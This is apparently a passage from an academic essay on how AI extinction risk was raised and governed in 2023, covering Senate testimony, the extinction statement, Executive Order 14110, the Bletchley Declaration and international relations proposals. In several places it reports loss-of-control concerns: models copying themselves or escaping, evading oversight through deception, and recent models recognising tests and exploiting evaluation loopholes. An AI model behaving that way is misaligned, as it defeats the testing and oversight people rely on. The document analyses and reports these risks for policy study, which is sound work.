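### Altman at the Senate

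Altman testified under oath on 16 May, before the Senate subcommittee that Blumenthal chaired. Blumenthal read out an old remark of Altman's, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the "greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of the effect on jobs, which was Blumenthal's own biggest nightmare. Altman responded only about jobs. Another witness, the psychologist Gary Marcus, pointed out that Altman had not said what he feared most, and said he doubted it was unemployment. Altman then said that his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", and that if the technology went wrong "it can go quite wrong". His answer was rather vague, given that White House officials had written about extinction in a public report seven years earlier.

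His requests were more exact. Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might use the technology to kill everyone, and to name two or three reforms. Altman proposed:

1. an agency that would license any AI effort above a certain level of capability, and could take the licence away;
2. safety tests that a model must pass before release, for example on whether it can copy itself and escape onto the internet;
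3. audits by independent experts.

Senator Jon Ossoff then asked what the threshold for requiring a licence should be. Altman said that the easiest test would be the amount of computing power that goes into a model, but that he preferred to go by capabilities, such as the ability to manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that the licences were meant for the approach to artificial general intelligence, not for what models could do in 2023.

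Altman also wanted international standards and cited the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. He thought the United States could lead because of its power over the AI companies and the small number of competitive chips. Senator Lindsey Graham replied that no world organization would get this right unless it dealt with China.

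The witnesses disagreed about what Congress should do. Marcus wanted a cabinet-level body and safety reviews like those for new medicines. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted rules for particular uses of AI, with existing regulators in charge. The senators spent most of their time on elections, copyright, privacy and children. They were struck that companies were asking for regulation, and Senator Richard Durbin summed up the companies' message as "stop me before I innovate again". Even so, Fortune (2023) reported no immediate sign that Congress would write sweeping new rules.

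### OpenAI's proposal for an inspectorate

On 22 May, six days after the hearing, Altman and his colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which was much blunter than Altman's testimony to the senators. They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would exceed expert skill in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. They wrote that, given "the possibility of existential risk", people could not merely react to events.

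They proposed that the leading projects coordinate, either by joining one project set up by major governments or by agreeing to limit how much capability could grow each year. Eventually, they thought, the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence. It would have authority over any effort above a threshold of capability or computing power, and could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance and restrict deployment. They wanted it to concentrate on existential risk and let individual countries decide matters such as what an AI may say. Companies would begin by adopting parts of the scheme voluntarily, and individual governments would then write it into their own rules. International relations scholars later examined how well the comparison with nuclear weapons holds up.

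The three also explained why they did not propose to stop. They expected huge benefits from superintelligence. They also thought that, with the cost of building it falling every year and more groups trying, prevention would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and even that might fail. But if costs keep falling, an inspectorate will eventually face the same problem as a ban, because it will have to find a great many small projects instead of watching a few large ones. An inspectorate looks workable mainly for as long as dangerous systems need vast data centres. OpenAI's suggestion that tracking computing power and energy use "could go a long way" is plausible for that period, but a ban would then also be more practicable than the three suggested.

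### One sentence about extinction

The last and best known of the warnings appeared on 30 May. In 22 words, by the count in AIwire's *AI Researchers Issue Warning* (2023), it said that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published the statement, and its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the main signatories, including Hinton, Bengio, Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei of Anthropic. Sutskever, the people who wrote the standard AI textbook, professors at Chinese universities and a former president of Estonia also signed, but Meta's leaders did not.

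Securitization theory fits the sentence only partly. The speakers were scientists and company heads, who had expertise and fame but could not commit any state to action. The sentence does not name a referent object, though everyone understood that it meant the extinction of humanity. That makes it an attempt at macrosecuritization, on behalf of the whole species. Much of the sentence's force came from the comparison with nuclear war and pandemics, because governments already accept both as matters of survival, and the signatories wanted them to treat AI the same way.

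The statement's intended audience is less clear, because "a global priority" is not addressed to any particular government. The Center wrote in its preamble that it wanted to "open up discussion", according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). The announcement on the forum LessWrong, *Statement on AI Extinction*, expresses the hope of bringing the danger further into the "overton window", the range of opinions that people can voice without seeming outlandish. Vincent's *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI* reports that the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, told an Australian broadcaster that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are". This suggests that the aim was mainly to make the fear respectable. The Center also cited a poll, taken before the statement came out, in which 61 per cent of Americans said that AI threatened humanity's future. At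 most, the poll shows moral support from the public, and it gives no government a mandate to act.

The sentence names a threat but proposes no measure against it, which is a serious gap for securitization theory. Hendrycks called separately for "global action" and an effort on the scale of that against nuclear war, but his co-signatories did not commit themselves to that. Leaving out a measure meant that people who wanted a ban and people who were building the systems could sign the same sentence. An added clause about licences or a pause would have lost some of them. Stix and Maas had proposed in 2021 that people who disagree about reasons should agree on a practical step. The signatories of 2023 instead agreed on a reason to act without specifying a step, so governments that accepted the warning could still choose almost any policy, including doing nothing.

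### What surveys of researchers found

To show what the wider profession thought, and not only the prominent signatories, journalists and campaigners mostly cited a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, a small research group. AI Impacts wrote to about 4,270 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 738 (17 per cent) replied. Their median estimate was a 5 per cent chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)".

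AI Impacts also asked smaller groups more specific questions. One group of 149 respondents gave a median probability of 5 per cent to "future AI advances causing human extinction" or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species. Another 162 answered almost the same question, but with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" as the cause, and their median was 10 per cent. The second outcome is a special case of the first, so its probability cannot be higher, and these numbers should not be read as measurements of the risk. The two groups may have differed, or the mention of losing control may have made disaster easier to picture.

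The survey's figures were soon quoted without their caveats. In the *New York Times* that March, Yuval Noah Harari, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin wrote that over 700 researchers had taken part and that half of those surveyed saw at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction or similar disempowerment. The 10 per cent figure came from only 162 of the respondents. A larger edition in late 2023, with 2,778 respondents and a response rate of about 15 per cent, produced medians of 5 or 10 per cent, again depending on the question's wording.

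People who know how to build AI are not necessarily good at forecasting its effects. In a tournament published in July 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and "superforecasters", people with strong records on ordinary political and economic questions, to estimate the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100. The specialists' median was 3 per cent, and the superforecasters' was 0.38 per cent. Months of exchanging arguments did little to close the gap. The surveys do support the modest claim that a good share of the field did not regard the danger as negligible. That was a change from 2016, when professional societies had told the White House not to worry.

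### Objections and replies

The pause letter's first footnote cites a paper on the dangers of language models by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their co-authors. Two days after the letter became public, they criticized it, replying that AI was already harming workers, artists and people whom automated systems misjudge, and that companies were causing these harms. They argued that talk of powerful digital minds drew attention away from those companies and the people they hurt. Others made this distraction objection throughout the spring.

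Hendrycks answered that society has to deal with present harms *and* look ahead, since few people had thought about pandemics before COVID-19. That is true, but it does not fully answer the objection, because attention and parliamentary time are limited. The Senate hearing is better evidence against the objection. With the most prominent advocate of the extinction argument in front of them, the senators talked mostly about present harms, and one of them mistook a remark about human survival for one about jobs. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi later tested the objection in survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, and found that reading about existential risk did not make people less worried about immediate harms. The experiments measured public opinion, so they do not settle whether regulators or research funders shift their priorities.

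The capture objection concerns the proposed remedy, licensing. Regulatory capture happens when an industry bends regulation to its own benefit, and licences are a common way to do this because a rich company can afford the lawyers and audits that a newcomer cannot. In a June 2023 essay, the investor Marc Andreessen borrowed an old comparison with alcohol prohibition, which sincere Baptists wanted and bootleggers profited from. He cast AI company heads who sought licences as the bootleggers. Andreessen invests in AI start-ups, so he had a stake as well. At the hearing, Senator Cory Booker worried about how few companies controlled the field. Altman conceded that this carried dangers, but saw an advantage in having fewer developers to monitor.

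OpenAI replied that smaller companies and open-source projects should be free to work below the threshold without licences or audits. According to GeekWire (2023), Altman also said that oversight should fall most heavily on the few companies able to train the largest models, including his own. That would protect firms while they stayed small, but not a firm trying to catch up with OpenAI, which is the kind of competitor an incumbent would most like to hold back. Critics could also point to a June report in *TIME* that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to lighten its planned AI law, arguing that the company's general-purpose models were not high-risk in themselves. The two positions can be reconciled, since OpenAI had always said that current models needed only light rules, but together they meant that the company mainly welcomed regulation of systems it had not yet built. This is a reason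 to let someone other than the companies draft the rules, though it has no bearing on whether the danger is real.

A more cynical objection was that the warnings were advertising. Brian Merchant of the *Los Angeles Times* argued at the end of March that when a company calls its product powerful enough to end the world, it is also telling customers and investors how powerful the product is. Some of the publicity surely helped OpenAI, but advertising is a poor explanation for the whole episode. The argument that advanced AI threatens humanity is decades older than the products, and Altman's remark about the continued existence of humanity dates from 2015, before OpenAI had anything to sell. Many of the signatories were academics with no product, and Hinton gave up his job.

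LeCun, by then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the main technical case against the warnings. He had signed the 2015 letter but not the pause letter or the sentence about extinction. He argued that language models were a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence, partly because they write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Suppose that each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer irrecoverably off course. Then the probability that an answer of *n* tokens stays correct is

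P(correct) = (1 − *e*)ⁿ

With an error rate of 1 per cent per token, the chance that a 500-token answer is correct is less than 1 per cent. The weak point is the word "irrecoverably", because the formula assumes that errors are independent and that a model never notices and corrects one. The strong version of this argument is hard to reconcile with models released since late 2024, which work through long chains of steps and check them before answering.

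LeCun also denied that intelligence brings a wish to dominate. He said people have such drives because they evolved as social animals, and engineers need not build them into machines. People who believed in the danger could accept this and still cite Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that a system with no wish to dominate could still seek resources and self-preservation as means to its other goals. The two sides disagreed mainly about whether engineers can reliably give a capable system goals that avoid this behavior, and nobody in 2023 could settle that by experiment.

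On the day the extinction statement appeared, LeCun also wrote that it was premature to discuss making superhuman AI safe before anyone had a basic design for AI as clever as a dog. At a public debate in Toronto on 22 June, he and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against Bengio and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, who held that AI research posed an existential threat. About two-thirds of the audience thought it did beforehand, and slightly fewer did afterwards. Waiting for a basic design would do little harm if LeCun was right that it was far off. But rival states would need years to negotiate the inspectorate that OpenAI had in mind, and they would have to start well before anyone knew whether he was right.

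## June to December 2023: governments and the United Nations respond

Governments responded while scientists were still arguing. The heads of the leading AI companies had made their case at the White House and Downing Street before the extinction statement appeared, and officials began to repeat parts of that case within weeks.

### From company heads to heads of government

On 4 May 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of Alphabet, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI at the White House. President Joe Biden briefly joined the meeting and told them that their work had "enormous potential and enormous danger". Harris said afterwards that the companies had an "ethical, moral, and legal responsibility" to make their products safe.

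On 24 May the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, and their joint statement listed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". Eight weeks earlier his government had published a white paper that left AI to existing regulators and proposed no new law. On 7 June Sunak announced that Britain would host the first major summit on AI safety that autumn (Security Council Report, 2023). The change probably came from the warnings of the people building the systems and from a wish for Britain to lead on a subject that Washington and Brussels would otherwise dominate. New technical evidence hardly explains it, since GPT-4 was already out when the white paper appeared.

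On 12 June António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said that the alarm bells over generative AI were "deafening" and loudest from its developers. He said that scientists and experts had declared AI "an existential threat to humanity on a par with the risk of nuclear war", and that the world must take their warnings seriously. This overstated their signed statement, which listed AI alongside nuclear war as a priority but did not compare the size of the two risks. Guterres said he would favour an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, but that only member states could create one.

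### The Security Council meets on AI

Britain held the presidency of the UN Security Council in July and used it to call the Council's first formal meeting on AI, on 18 July. Security Council Report wrote in its *July 2023 Monthly Forecast* (2023) that "No outcome is anticipated" from the meeting.

Guterres again relied on the warnings of others, saying in *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that AI's creators had warned of "potentially catastrophic and existential risks". He added his own argument that the UN Charter's reference to protecting succeeding generations is a mandate to deal with long-term global risks, and that AI posed "just such a risk". He welcomed calls for a new UN body and named three possible models without choosing between them: the IAEA, which inspects; the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards;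 and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses scientific research. He also gave a good reason to doubt the IAEA model, since AI tools, unlike nuclear material, can cross borders and leave very little trace. He announced that he was appointing an advisory board, the one step he could take without the member states.

Two outside experts then briefed the Council. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, stressed AI's potential for misuse and its unpredictability. According to the United Nations' account, *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*, he gave the example of a system that helps people understand biology and could also help them build biological weapons. He asked governments to develop ways of testing AI systems, warning that otherwise a few companies would decide the future for everyone.

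According to the United Nations' verbatim record, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences said that both near-term and long-term AI carried "a risk of causing human extinction". In the near term, he argued, AI could exploit human weaknesses without understanding what life and death are. In the long term, he said, nobody had given a superintelligence any practical reason to protect people, and finding one might take decades. Zeng, who spoke as a scientist and not for the Chinese government, asked only for a working group of experts under the Security Council.

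The three governments that mattered most to the subject described it quite differently:

- James Cleverly, the British foreign secretary, spoke of strategic stability, deterrence and the danger that AI might help states or terrorists to acquire weapons of mass destruction. He mentioned "risks to humanity" only in passing, and spent as long on the benefits.
- Jeffrey DeLaurentis, for the United States, listed disinformation, bias, cyberattacks and human rights abuses. He described voluntary guidelines at home and a proposed declaration on military AI, and did not raise loss of control or human survival.
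- Zhang Jun, China's ambassador, wanted to keep AI from "running away from us like a wild horse". He said that states must ensure that "risks beyond human control do not occur" and that people can always press a pause button.

The Chinese statement was the most explicit of the three about loss of control. (Another English version, *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI*, has "stop button" instead of "pause button", so readers shouldn't infer much from the word.) In the same speech, Zhang accused certain developed countries of seeking "technological hegemony" and obstructing the progress of others. He was evidently thinking of the restrictions Washington had imposed in October 2022 on selling advanced chips to China. Chinese officials have since often combined warnings about loss of control with this accusation, which makes it harder for American officials to take the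 warnings at face value.

Of all the members, Mozambique came closest to proposing an exceptional measure. According to the verbatim record, its deputy foreign minister, Manuel Gonçalves, said that if credible evidence emerged that AI posed an existential risk, states should negotiate a treaty to govern and monitor its use. The UN's press summary, which is less authoritative, omits the "if" and has him refer to "credible evidence" as though it already existed.

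Brazil's ambassador, Sérgio França Danese, used the scholars' own term when he warned the Council "not to overly securitize the topic", a concern similar to Wæver's. He argued that AI had developed mainly as a civilian technology and that its largest effects would probably come from peaceful uses, so the General Assembly, where every state has a seat, suited the topic better than the fifteen-member Council. But in the same speech he called for a very stern warning about AI combined with weapons of mass destruction. Ghana's ambassador, Harold Agyeman, described a version of the security dilemma. He said atomic history shows that when one state pursues a decisive advantage, others try to cancel it.

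### How leaders described the danger that autumn

Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, read out the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction risk from AI in her annual State of the Union speech to the European Parliament on 13 September. She proposed a global panel on AI modelled on the IPCC, and praised the EU's draft AI law as a blueprint for the world. In the same passage she offered European start-ups the use of the EU's supercomputers to train their models. The extinction warning did not conflict with this industrial policy because none of her proposals would slow AI development.

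On 18 October, Xi Jinping announced China's Global AI Governance Initiative at a Beijing forum for countries in the Belt and Road programme, China's overseas investment scheme. The initiative calls for developers to ensure that AI "always remains under human control" and for governments to test systems according to their level of risk. It supports talks within the UN on an international institution for AI. It also opposes "exclusive groups" and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply of AI technology. The United States had tightened its chip restrictions the day before. The initiative is a statement of principles, with no duties or timetable. It presents human control as something that good development should preserve, but does not discuss what might happen to humanity if developers lost it.

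In a speech in London on 26 October, a week before his summit, Sunak said that in the most unlikely but extreme cases "humanity could lose control of AI completely". He also quoted the extinction statement, but added that experts disagreed about whether this could ever happen and that people need not lose sleep over it. He concluded that Britain should not "rush to regulate", since a government cannot write sensible laws about something it does not yet understand. That was reasonable for a first year, but it meant that Sunak put no legal duty on the companies, although he had given the clearest warning of any head of government in 2023.

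### Promises from American companies, then a duty to report

On 21 July, the White House announced voluntary commitments by seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more joined in September. The companies agreed to have employees and outsiders attack their models before release to find dangerous behaviour, a practice called red-teaming. The tests would cover biological, chemical and cyber risks, and whether a model could copy itself. The companies also agreed to protect their unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), share information about risks with each other and with governments, and publish reports on what each significant new model could and could not do.

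No statute backed these promises, and they set no threshold in computing power. Most applied only to models more powerful than GPT-4 and the other leading models on sale that July. If a company broke a promise, the Federal Trade Commission might have pursued it for deceiving the public, but nobody had a legal power created specifically to enforce the promises.

Biden made part of this mandatory on 30 October. Most of *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) concerns other matters, including workers, privacy, civil rights and the government's own use of AI, but Section 4.2 bears on survival. It gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from any company developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The term means a large general-purpose model that could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy or public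 health. The order gives three examples of such tasks. Two are forms of misuse: making it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and automating powerful cyberattacks. The third is loss of control, described as "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

Companies had to keep the government informed about:

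1. their training runs, current and planned, and how they protected them against sophisticated attackers;
2. who owned and held the model weights, and how they guarded them;
3. the results of their red-team tests, and what they had done in response.

Until federal scientists issued guidance on testing, the third item had to include any tests a company had run related to biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, and "self-replication or propagation".

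The definition is vague, so Biden added a provisional threshold that a company could check with arithmetic. The duty covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report where they were and how powerful they were, starting at a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second. The two main numbers fit together. A cluster at the lower limit would reach the threshold for models in

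10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or about 11.6 days

at full theoretical speed. Real training runs use perhaps a third of that speed, so the job would take about a month. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4 at around 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold, and no model known in October 2023 exceeded it. Biden was therefore regulating the next generation of models, much as Altman had suggested to the senators in May.

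Computing power is a crude measure of danger. Developers learn to get more from the same number of operations, so a fixed threshold misses increasingly capable models. Biden told the Commerce Department to update the technical conditions regularly, but this would have solved the problem only if officials had kept up. By setting a lower threshold for biological models, the administration had already acknowledged that a small specialised system might be as dangerous as a large general one.

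Biden's order relied on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War, to let presidents direct industry for national defence. The Act lets the government demand information from companies, and wilful refusal is punishable by a fine or up to a year in prison. Some Republicans and business groups objected that Congress had never meant the Act to be used to supervise software. A second provision of the order, which would require cloud companies to report foreigners training large models on American machines, relied on emergency economic powers and on a national emergency that Obama had declared in 2015 over cyberattacks.

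Biden imposed a fairly ordinary reporting requirement, using a wartime statute and a declared emergency that look like the exceptional powers securitization theorists write about. A company had to tell the government about dangerous test results, but section 4.2 gave no official the power to stop it from releasing the model, whereas Altman had proposed a licence that an agency could withdraw. The order's referent object was also the nation rather than humanity. In his opening section Biden listed fraud, discrimination, disinformation, lost jobs, weaker competition and "risks to national security", but did not mention human survival.

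In January 2024 the White House announced that the Commerce Department had begun requiring these reports. The department proposed a permanent rule that September but never completed it. The order was revoked on 20 January 2025, according to Counsel Stack, a legal database.

### The Bletchley Declaration

Sunak held his summit on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park, where Turing and Good had worked during the Second World War. On the first day, 28 countries and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. The countries included the United States, China, India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and Ukraine, but not Russia. New Zealand joined a year later.

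The Bletchley Declaration states that particular risks arise at the "frontier" of AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models and certain narrow systems that could be as harmful. The dangers it lists are intentional misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". In its strongest sentence, the signatories recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and wrote that the risks were hard to predict partly because nobody fully understood what the models could do.

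"Catastrophic" is weaker than "existential", and the declaration does not mention extinction. Still, China and the United States had both signed a document that lists problems of control among the risks of advanced AI and also states that catastrophic harm could occur without anyone intending it.

The declaration required no specific action and included no development limits, inspections or penalties. The countries resolved to cooperate in identifying and understanding the risks, to act on them "as appropriate", to support a network of scientific research, and to continue their discussions. They agreed that companies building unusually powerful systems had "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety and encouraged them to be open about their plans. They also accepted that policies might differ according to each country's circumstances and laws. As with the open letter of 2015, the mild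 wording allowed parties who disagreed about most other things to sign.

On the second day, a smaller group discussed testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the EU and ten companies as participants. The governments and companies agreed that states should play a part in testing the most capable models before and after release, particularly for risks to national security. This was closer to a working arrangement than anything in the declaration, but it was also voluntary and did not include China, the rival whose cooperation a global policy on loss of control would most need.

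### Harris asks whose existence is at stake

While the delegates met at Bletchley, Harris gave a speech at the American embassy in London. She said that AI might enable cyberattacks on a new scale and biological weapons that could endanger millions of people. She called these dangers profound and said that people describe them as existential because they "could endanger the very existence of humanity". Then she turned to harms that AI was already causing. If an old man loses his health plan because of a faulty algorithm, she asked, "is that not existential for him?" She asked the same about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with fake explicit photographs, about the family of a young father wrongly imprisoned because of biased facial recognition, and about democracies in which people can no longer tell fact from fiction.

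Harris was changing the referent object from the species to the person, which is the "human security" frame that Sears had contrasted with his own. Her moral claim is hard to fault, since a man who dies for want of treatment has lost everything, however many others survive. It also addressed a grievance that more than 100 civil society groups and experts had raised in an open letter to Sunak. They called the summit a missed opportunity because it favoured big companies and distant dangers over people already affected by AI.

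Used this way, "existential" no longer identifies a particular kind of danger. None of Harris's first three cases is existential on Bostrom's definition, and the fourth would be only if the damage to democracy were global and permanent. Governments need to distinguish harms they can correct afterwards from harms that would leave nobody to correct them, because learning from mistakes works only for the former. Harris wanted action on both and did not claim that they were the same size. But anyone who counts how often officials say "existential" has to check what they applied it to.

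### Two institutes for testing

Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute at the summit. The British one grew out of a taskforce that Sunak's government had set up in the spring with £100 million. In a written statement to Parliament, ministers described it as the first in the world and said it would build the state's capacity to test AI systems and research their safety. Its mission, according to its founding document, was to minimize "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Staff would examine whether models could help people do harm, and whether the models had abilities that could lead to loss of control, such as deceiving their operators or copying themselves.

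Harris announced the American institute in her London speech. Officials placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the part of the Commerce Department that writes technical standards. The new institute would produce guidelines and test models. The British and American institutes both changed their names in 2025.

The institutes gave governments their own bodies for testing AI models, which they had lacked in the spring, when even the outside testing of GPT-4 was done at OpenAI's invitation. But the British government said its institute was not a regulator, and neither institute could compel a company to hand over a model. *Politico* reported in April 2024 that most of the leading companies had still not given the British testers access to models before release. Access later improved but still depended on the companies' consent.

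### Talks with China and a law in Europe

Biden and Xi met on 15 November at an estate in Woodside, California. The White House reported that they had affirmed the need to "address the risks of advanced AI systems" through talks between the two governments, and the Chinese account also mentioned a dialogue on AI. Neither government published an agenda, and the first session took place only the following May, in Geneva. The agreement was a small step, but it was the first sign that Washington would discuss AI with Beijing directly. Senator Graham had said in the spring that no global arrangement would work without China.

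The European Union came closest to a lasting law. On 8 December, negotiators for its governments and parliament reached a provisional agreement on the AI Act. Most of the act covers particular uses of AI, such as hiring and policing, but a late addition covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model is presumed to belong to this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of Biden's threshold. Developers of such models have to test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The preamble to the final text, adopted in 2024, repeats almost word for word the non-binding Bletchley declaration's phrase about "unintended issues of control".

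### The report that Bletchley commissioned

The countries at Bletchley also backed a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI, chaired by Yoshua Bengio. This became the *International AI Safety Report*. Bengio's team published an interim version in May 2024 for the next summit, in Seoul, and the first full edition in January 2025. The second followed in February 2026, with contributions from more than 100 experts.

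People often compare Bengio's report to the IPCC's, but governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, so they can hardly disown them later. For Bengio's report, governments and international bodies nominate an advisory panel, and the writers decide what goes in. This lets the writers be franker but commits the governments to less. *TIME* reported that the United States, which had backed the first edition, declined to back the second.

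In the 2026 edition, Bengio and his colleagues judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control, but were improving in relevant areas, such as working on their own for longer. To escape control, a system would need to evade oversight, carry out long plans and stop people from taking countermeasures. Experts disagreed widely about whether loss of control would ever happen. Some who thought it unlikely still wanted governments to prepare because the harm could extend to human extinction.

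That edition reported new evidence that it had become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. A model that behaves differently under test could pass even if it had a dangerous ability. This matters for the policy of 2023 because the White House, the two institutes and the group at Bletchley had all made testing their main safeguard. It also weakens the reassurance in the same chapter, since researchers who judge that current systems are not capable enough rely partly on such tests. The finding does not show that any model intends to escape, and the edition describes systems from around the end of 2025.

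### The year against the yardstick

| | Named the danger? | Charged a body? | Imposed duties or spent money? | Negotiated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes, through Harris | Yes, its safety institute | Yes, a duty to report | Agreed to hold talks with China |
| Britain | Yes, through Sunak | Yes, its safety institute | £100 million, but no duties on companies | Hosted the Bletchley talks |
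| European Union | Yes, when von der Leyen quoted the scientists | Not yet | Agreed a law, not yet in force | Joined the Bletchley text |
| China | Partly: loss of control, but not survival | No new body announced | None tied to this danger | Joined the Bletchley text and agreed to hold talks |

Some of these answers are generous. Britain first gave its £100 million to a taskforce that was meant to help the country build and adopt AI as well as work on safety. The answers in the last column are the weakest. The drafters at Bletchley bargained over wording, but their only definite commitments were to support research and to meet again. The Security Council meeting does not count, because its members only gave speeches.

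The answers also concern different referent objects. Sunak and von der Leyen warned of human extinction, but neither had a binding rule in force to accompany the warning. By the end of 2023, only the United States had ordered companies to do anything, and it had done so under a defence statute, to protect the country.

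## 2023 and 2024: international relations scholars take up the question

Until 2023 most international relations scholars who wrote about AI treated it as a matter of weapons and the balance of power. In the summer of 2023 some of them began to ask what states could do together about advanced AI itself. *Foreign Affairs*, a Council on Foreign Relations magazine that diplomats and ministers read, though it is not peer-reviewed, ran two long articles on the subject within two months. Ian Bremmer, who co-wrote the first, recalled in GZERO Media's *Can we govern AI before it's too late?* that a year earlier no world leader he met had brought up AI, and that now every one of them did.

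### Two articles in Foreign Affairs

In *The AI power paradox* (2023), Ian Bremmer, a political scientist who runs a political risk consultancy, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who then headed the AI company Inflection, start from how easily AI spreads. A trained model is software, so people can copy or steal it. Meta's Llama model leaked in March 2023, within days of its release. Companies, rather than governments, decide what the leading models can do and who may use them. The United States and China each fear the other's lead more than they fear the technology, so neither will slow down. Bremmer and Suleyman conclude that rules agreed among states alone will not work.

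They call their alternative "technoprudentialism", after the policies financial authorities use to watch for dangers to the whole banking system. It would need at least three bodies. One would assess the science, as the IPCC does for climate change. Another would manage the rivalry between the United States and China, partly by monitoring chips and data centres. A third, a "Geotechnology Stability Board", would respond to crises and could have dangerous open-source models taken off the internet. Companies would sign the agreements too, although states would keep a final veto.

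Suleyman ran one of the companies that would get a seat, though the article does warn against regulatory capture. A bigger problem is that Bremmer and Suleyman want a system without gaps, because a single badly governed country or company could release a disastrous model. Almost no treaty could meet that standard, and they admit that the political will is missing. They also say little about human survival. They call the danger of AI escaping human control "admittedly speculative" and mainly want to protect stability among states.

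Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, was doubtful about controlling AI in 2019, when he said that AI weapons might be harder to control than nuclear ones because each side gains from the other's ignorance, according to MIT Technology Review's *AI arms control may not be possible, warns Henry Kissinger* (2019). By 2023, he thought that governments had to try. In *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023), he and Graham Allison, a leading Cold War scholar at Harvard, argue for this from the history of the Cold War.

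Kissinger and Allison argued that no great power had ever given up a technology that a rival might use to threaten its survival. They therefore rejected the six-month pause, Yudkowsky's ban and Marcus's proposed global authority as repeats of nuclear-era proposals that failed. But the Cold War rivals did limit particular dangers while still competing. They stopped testing nuclear bombs in the atmosphere, restricted missile defences and worked together to keep other states from getting nuclear weapons. Kissinger and Allison thought that only the United States and China could train the most sophisticated models, and that this gave the two governments a short time to settle matters between themselves.

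They proposed that Biden and Xi talk privately about AI that November and that a joint group of scientists advise them afterwards. They also proposed an American commission to draft mandatory safeguards, including stress tests for extreme risks. Formal negotiations and an agency comparable to the IAEA would follow later. Biden and Xi did agree to hold talks on AI a month after the article appeared, though the timing doesn't prove that the article influenced them. A year later, in *National Insecurity of AI*, Allison (2024) still recommended nuclear history as a guide because confident answers about the risks were lacking.

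The claim about great powers is too strong. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, during the Cold War. But his advisers thought those weapons added little for a country that already had nuclear ones, and neither the US nor the Chinese government thinks that about advanced AI.

The Strategist's *AI, arms control and the new cold war* raises a more practical objection. Washington would be asking China to help keep dangerous AI out of other hands while enforcing chip controls against China. There is a precedent for doing both, since the United States and its allies restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc while Washington and Moscow negotiated the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. But the Soviet Union already had the bomb and gave up little under the treaty, whereas American officials want to hold China back in the technology the two countries would be discussing.

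### Four jobs for an international body

Proposals for an international AI organization predate ChatGPT. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020) argues for one with powers to legislate, settle disputes and enforce its rulings. OpenAI's May 2023 call for an inspectorate brought the idea to a much larger audience, and scholars began to ask which existing agency, if any, would be a good model.

Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, began instead with the jobs that needed doing. Their group included scholars of international institutions, Yoshua Bengio, and employees of Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They sorted the jobs into four imaginary organizations:

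| Job | Proposed body | Existing models | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus | Commission on Frontier AI | IPCC | Little research to assess; political pressure |
| Standards and inspection | Advanced AI Governance Organization | IAEA; civil aviation and anti-money-laundering bodies | Slow rule-making; states may stay out |
| Access to benefits | Frontier AI Collaborative | Gavi, the vaccine alliance; the IAEA's fuel bank | Sharing useful systems may spread dangerous ones |
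| Joint safety research | AI Safety Project | CERN, the European physics laboratory | Companies guard their models; talent leaves the companies |

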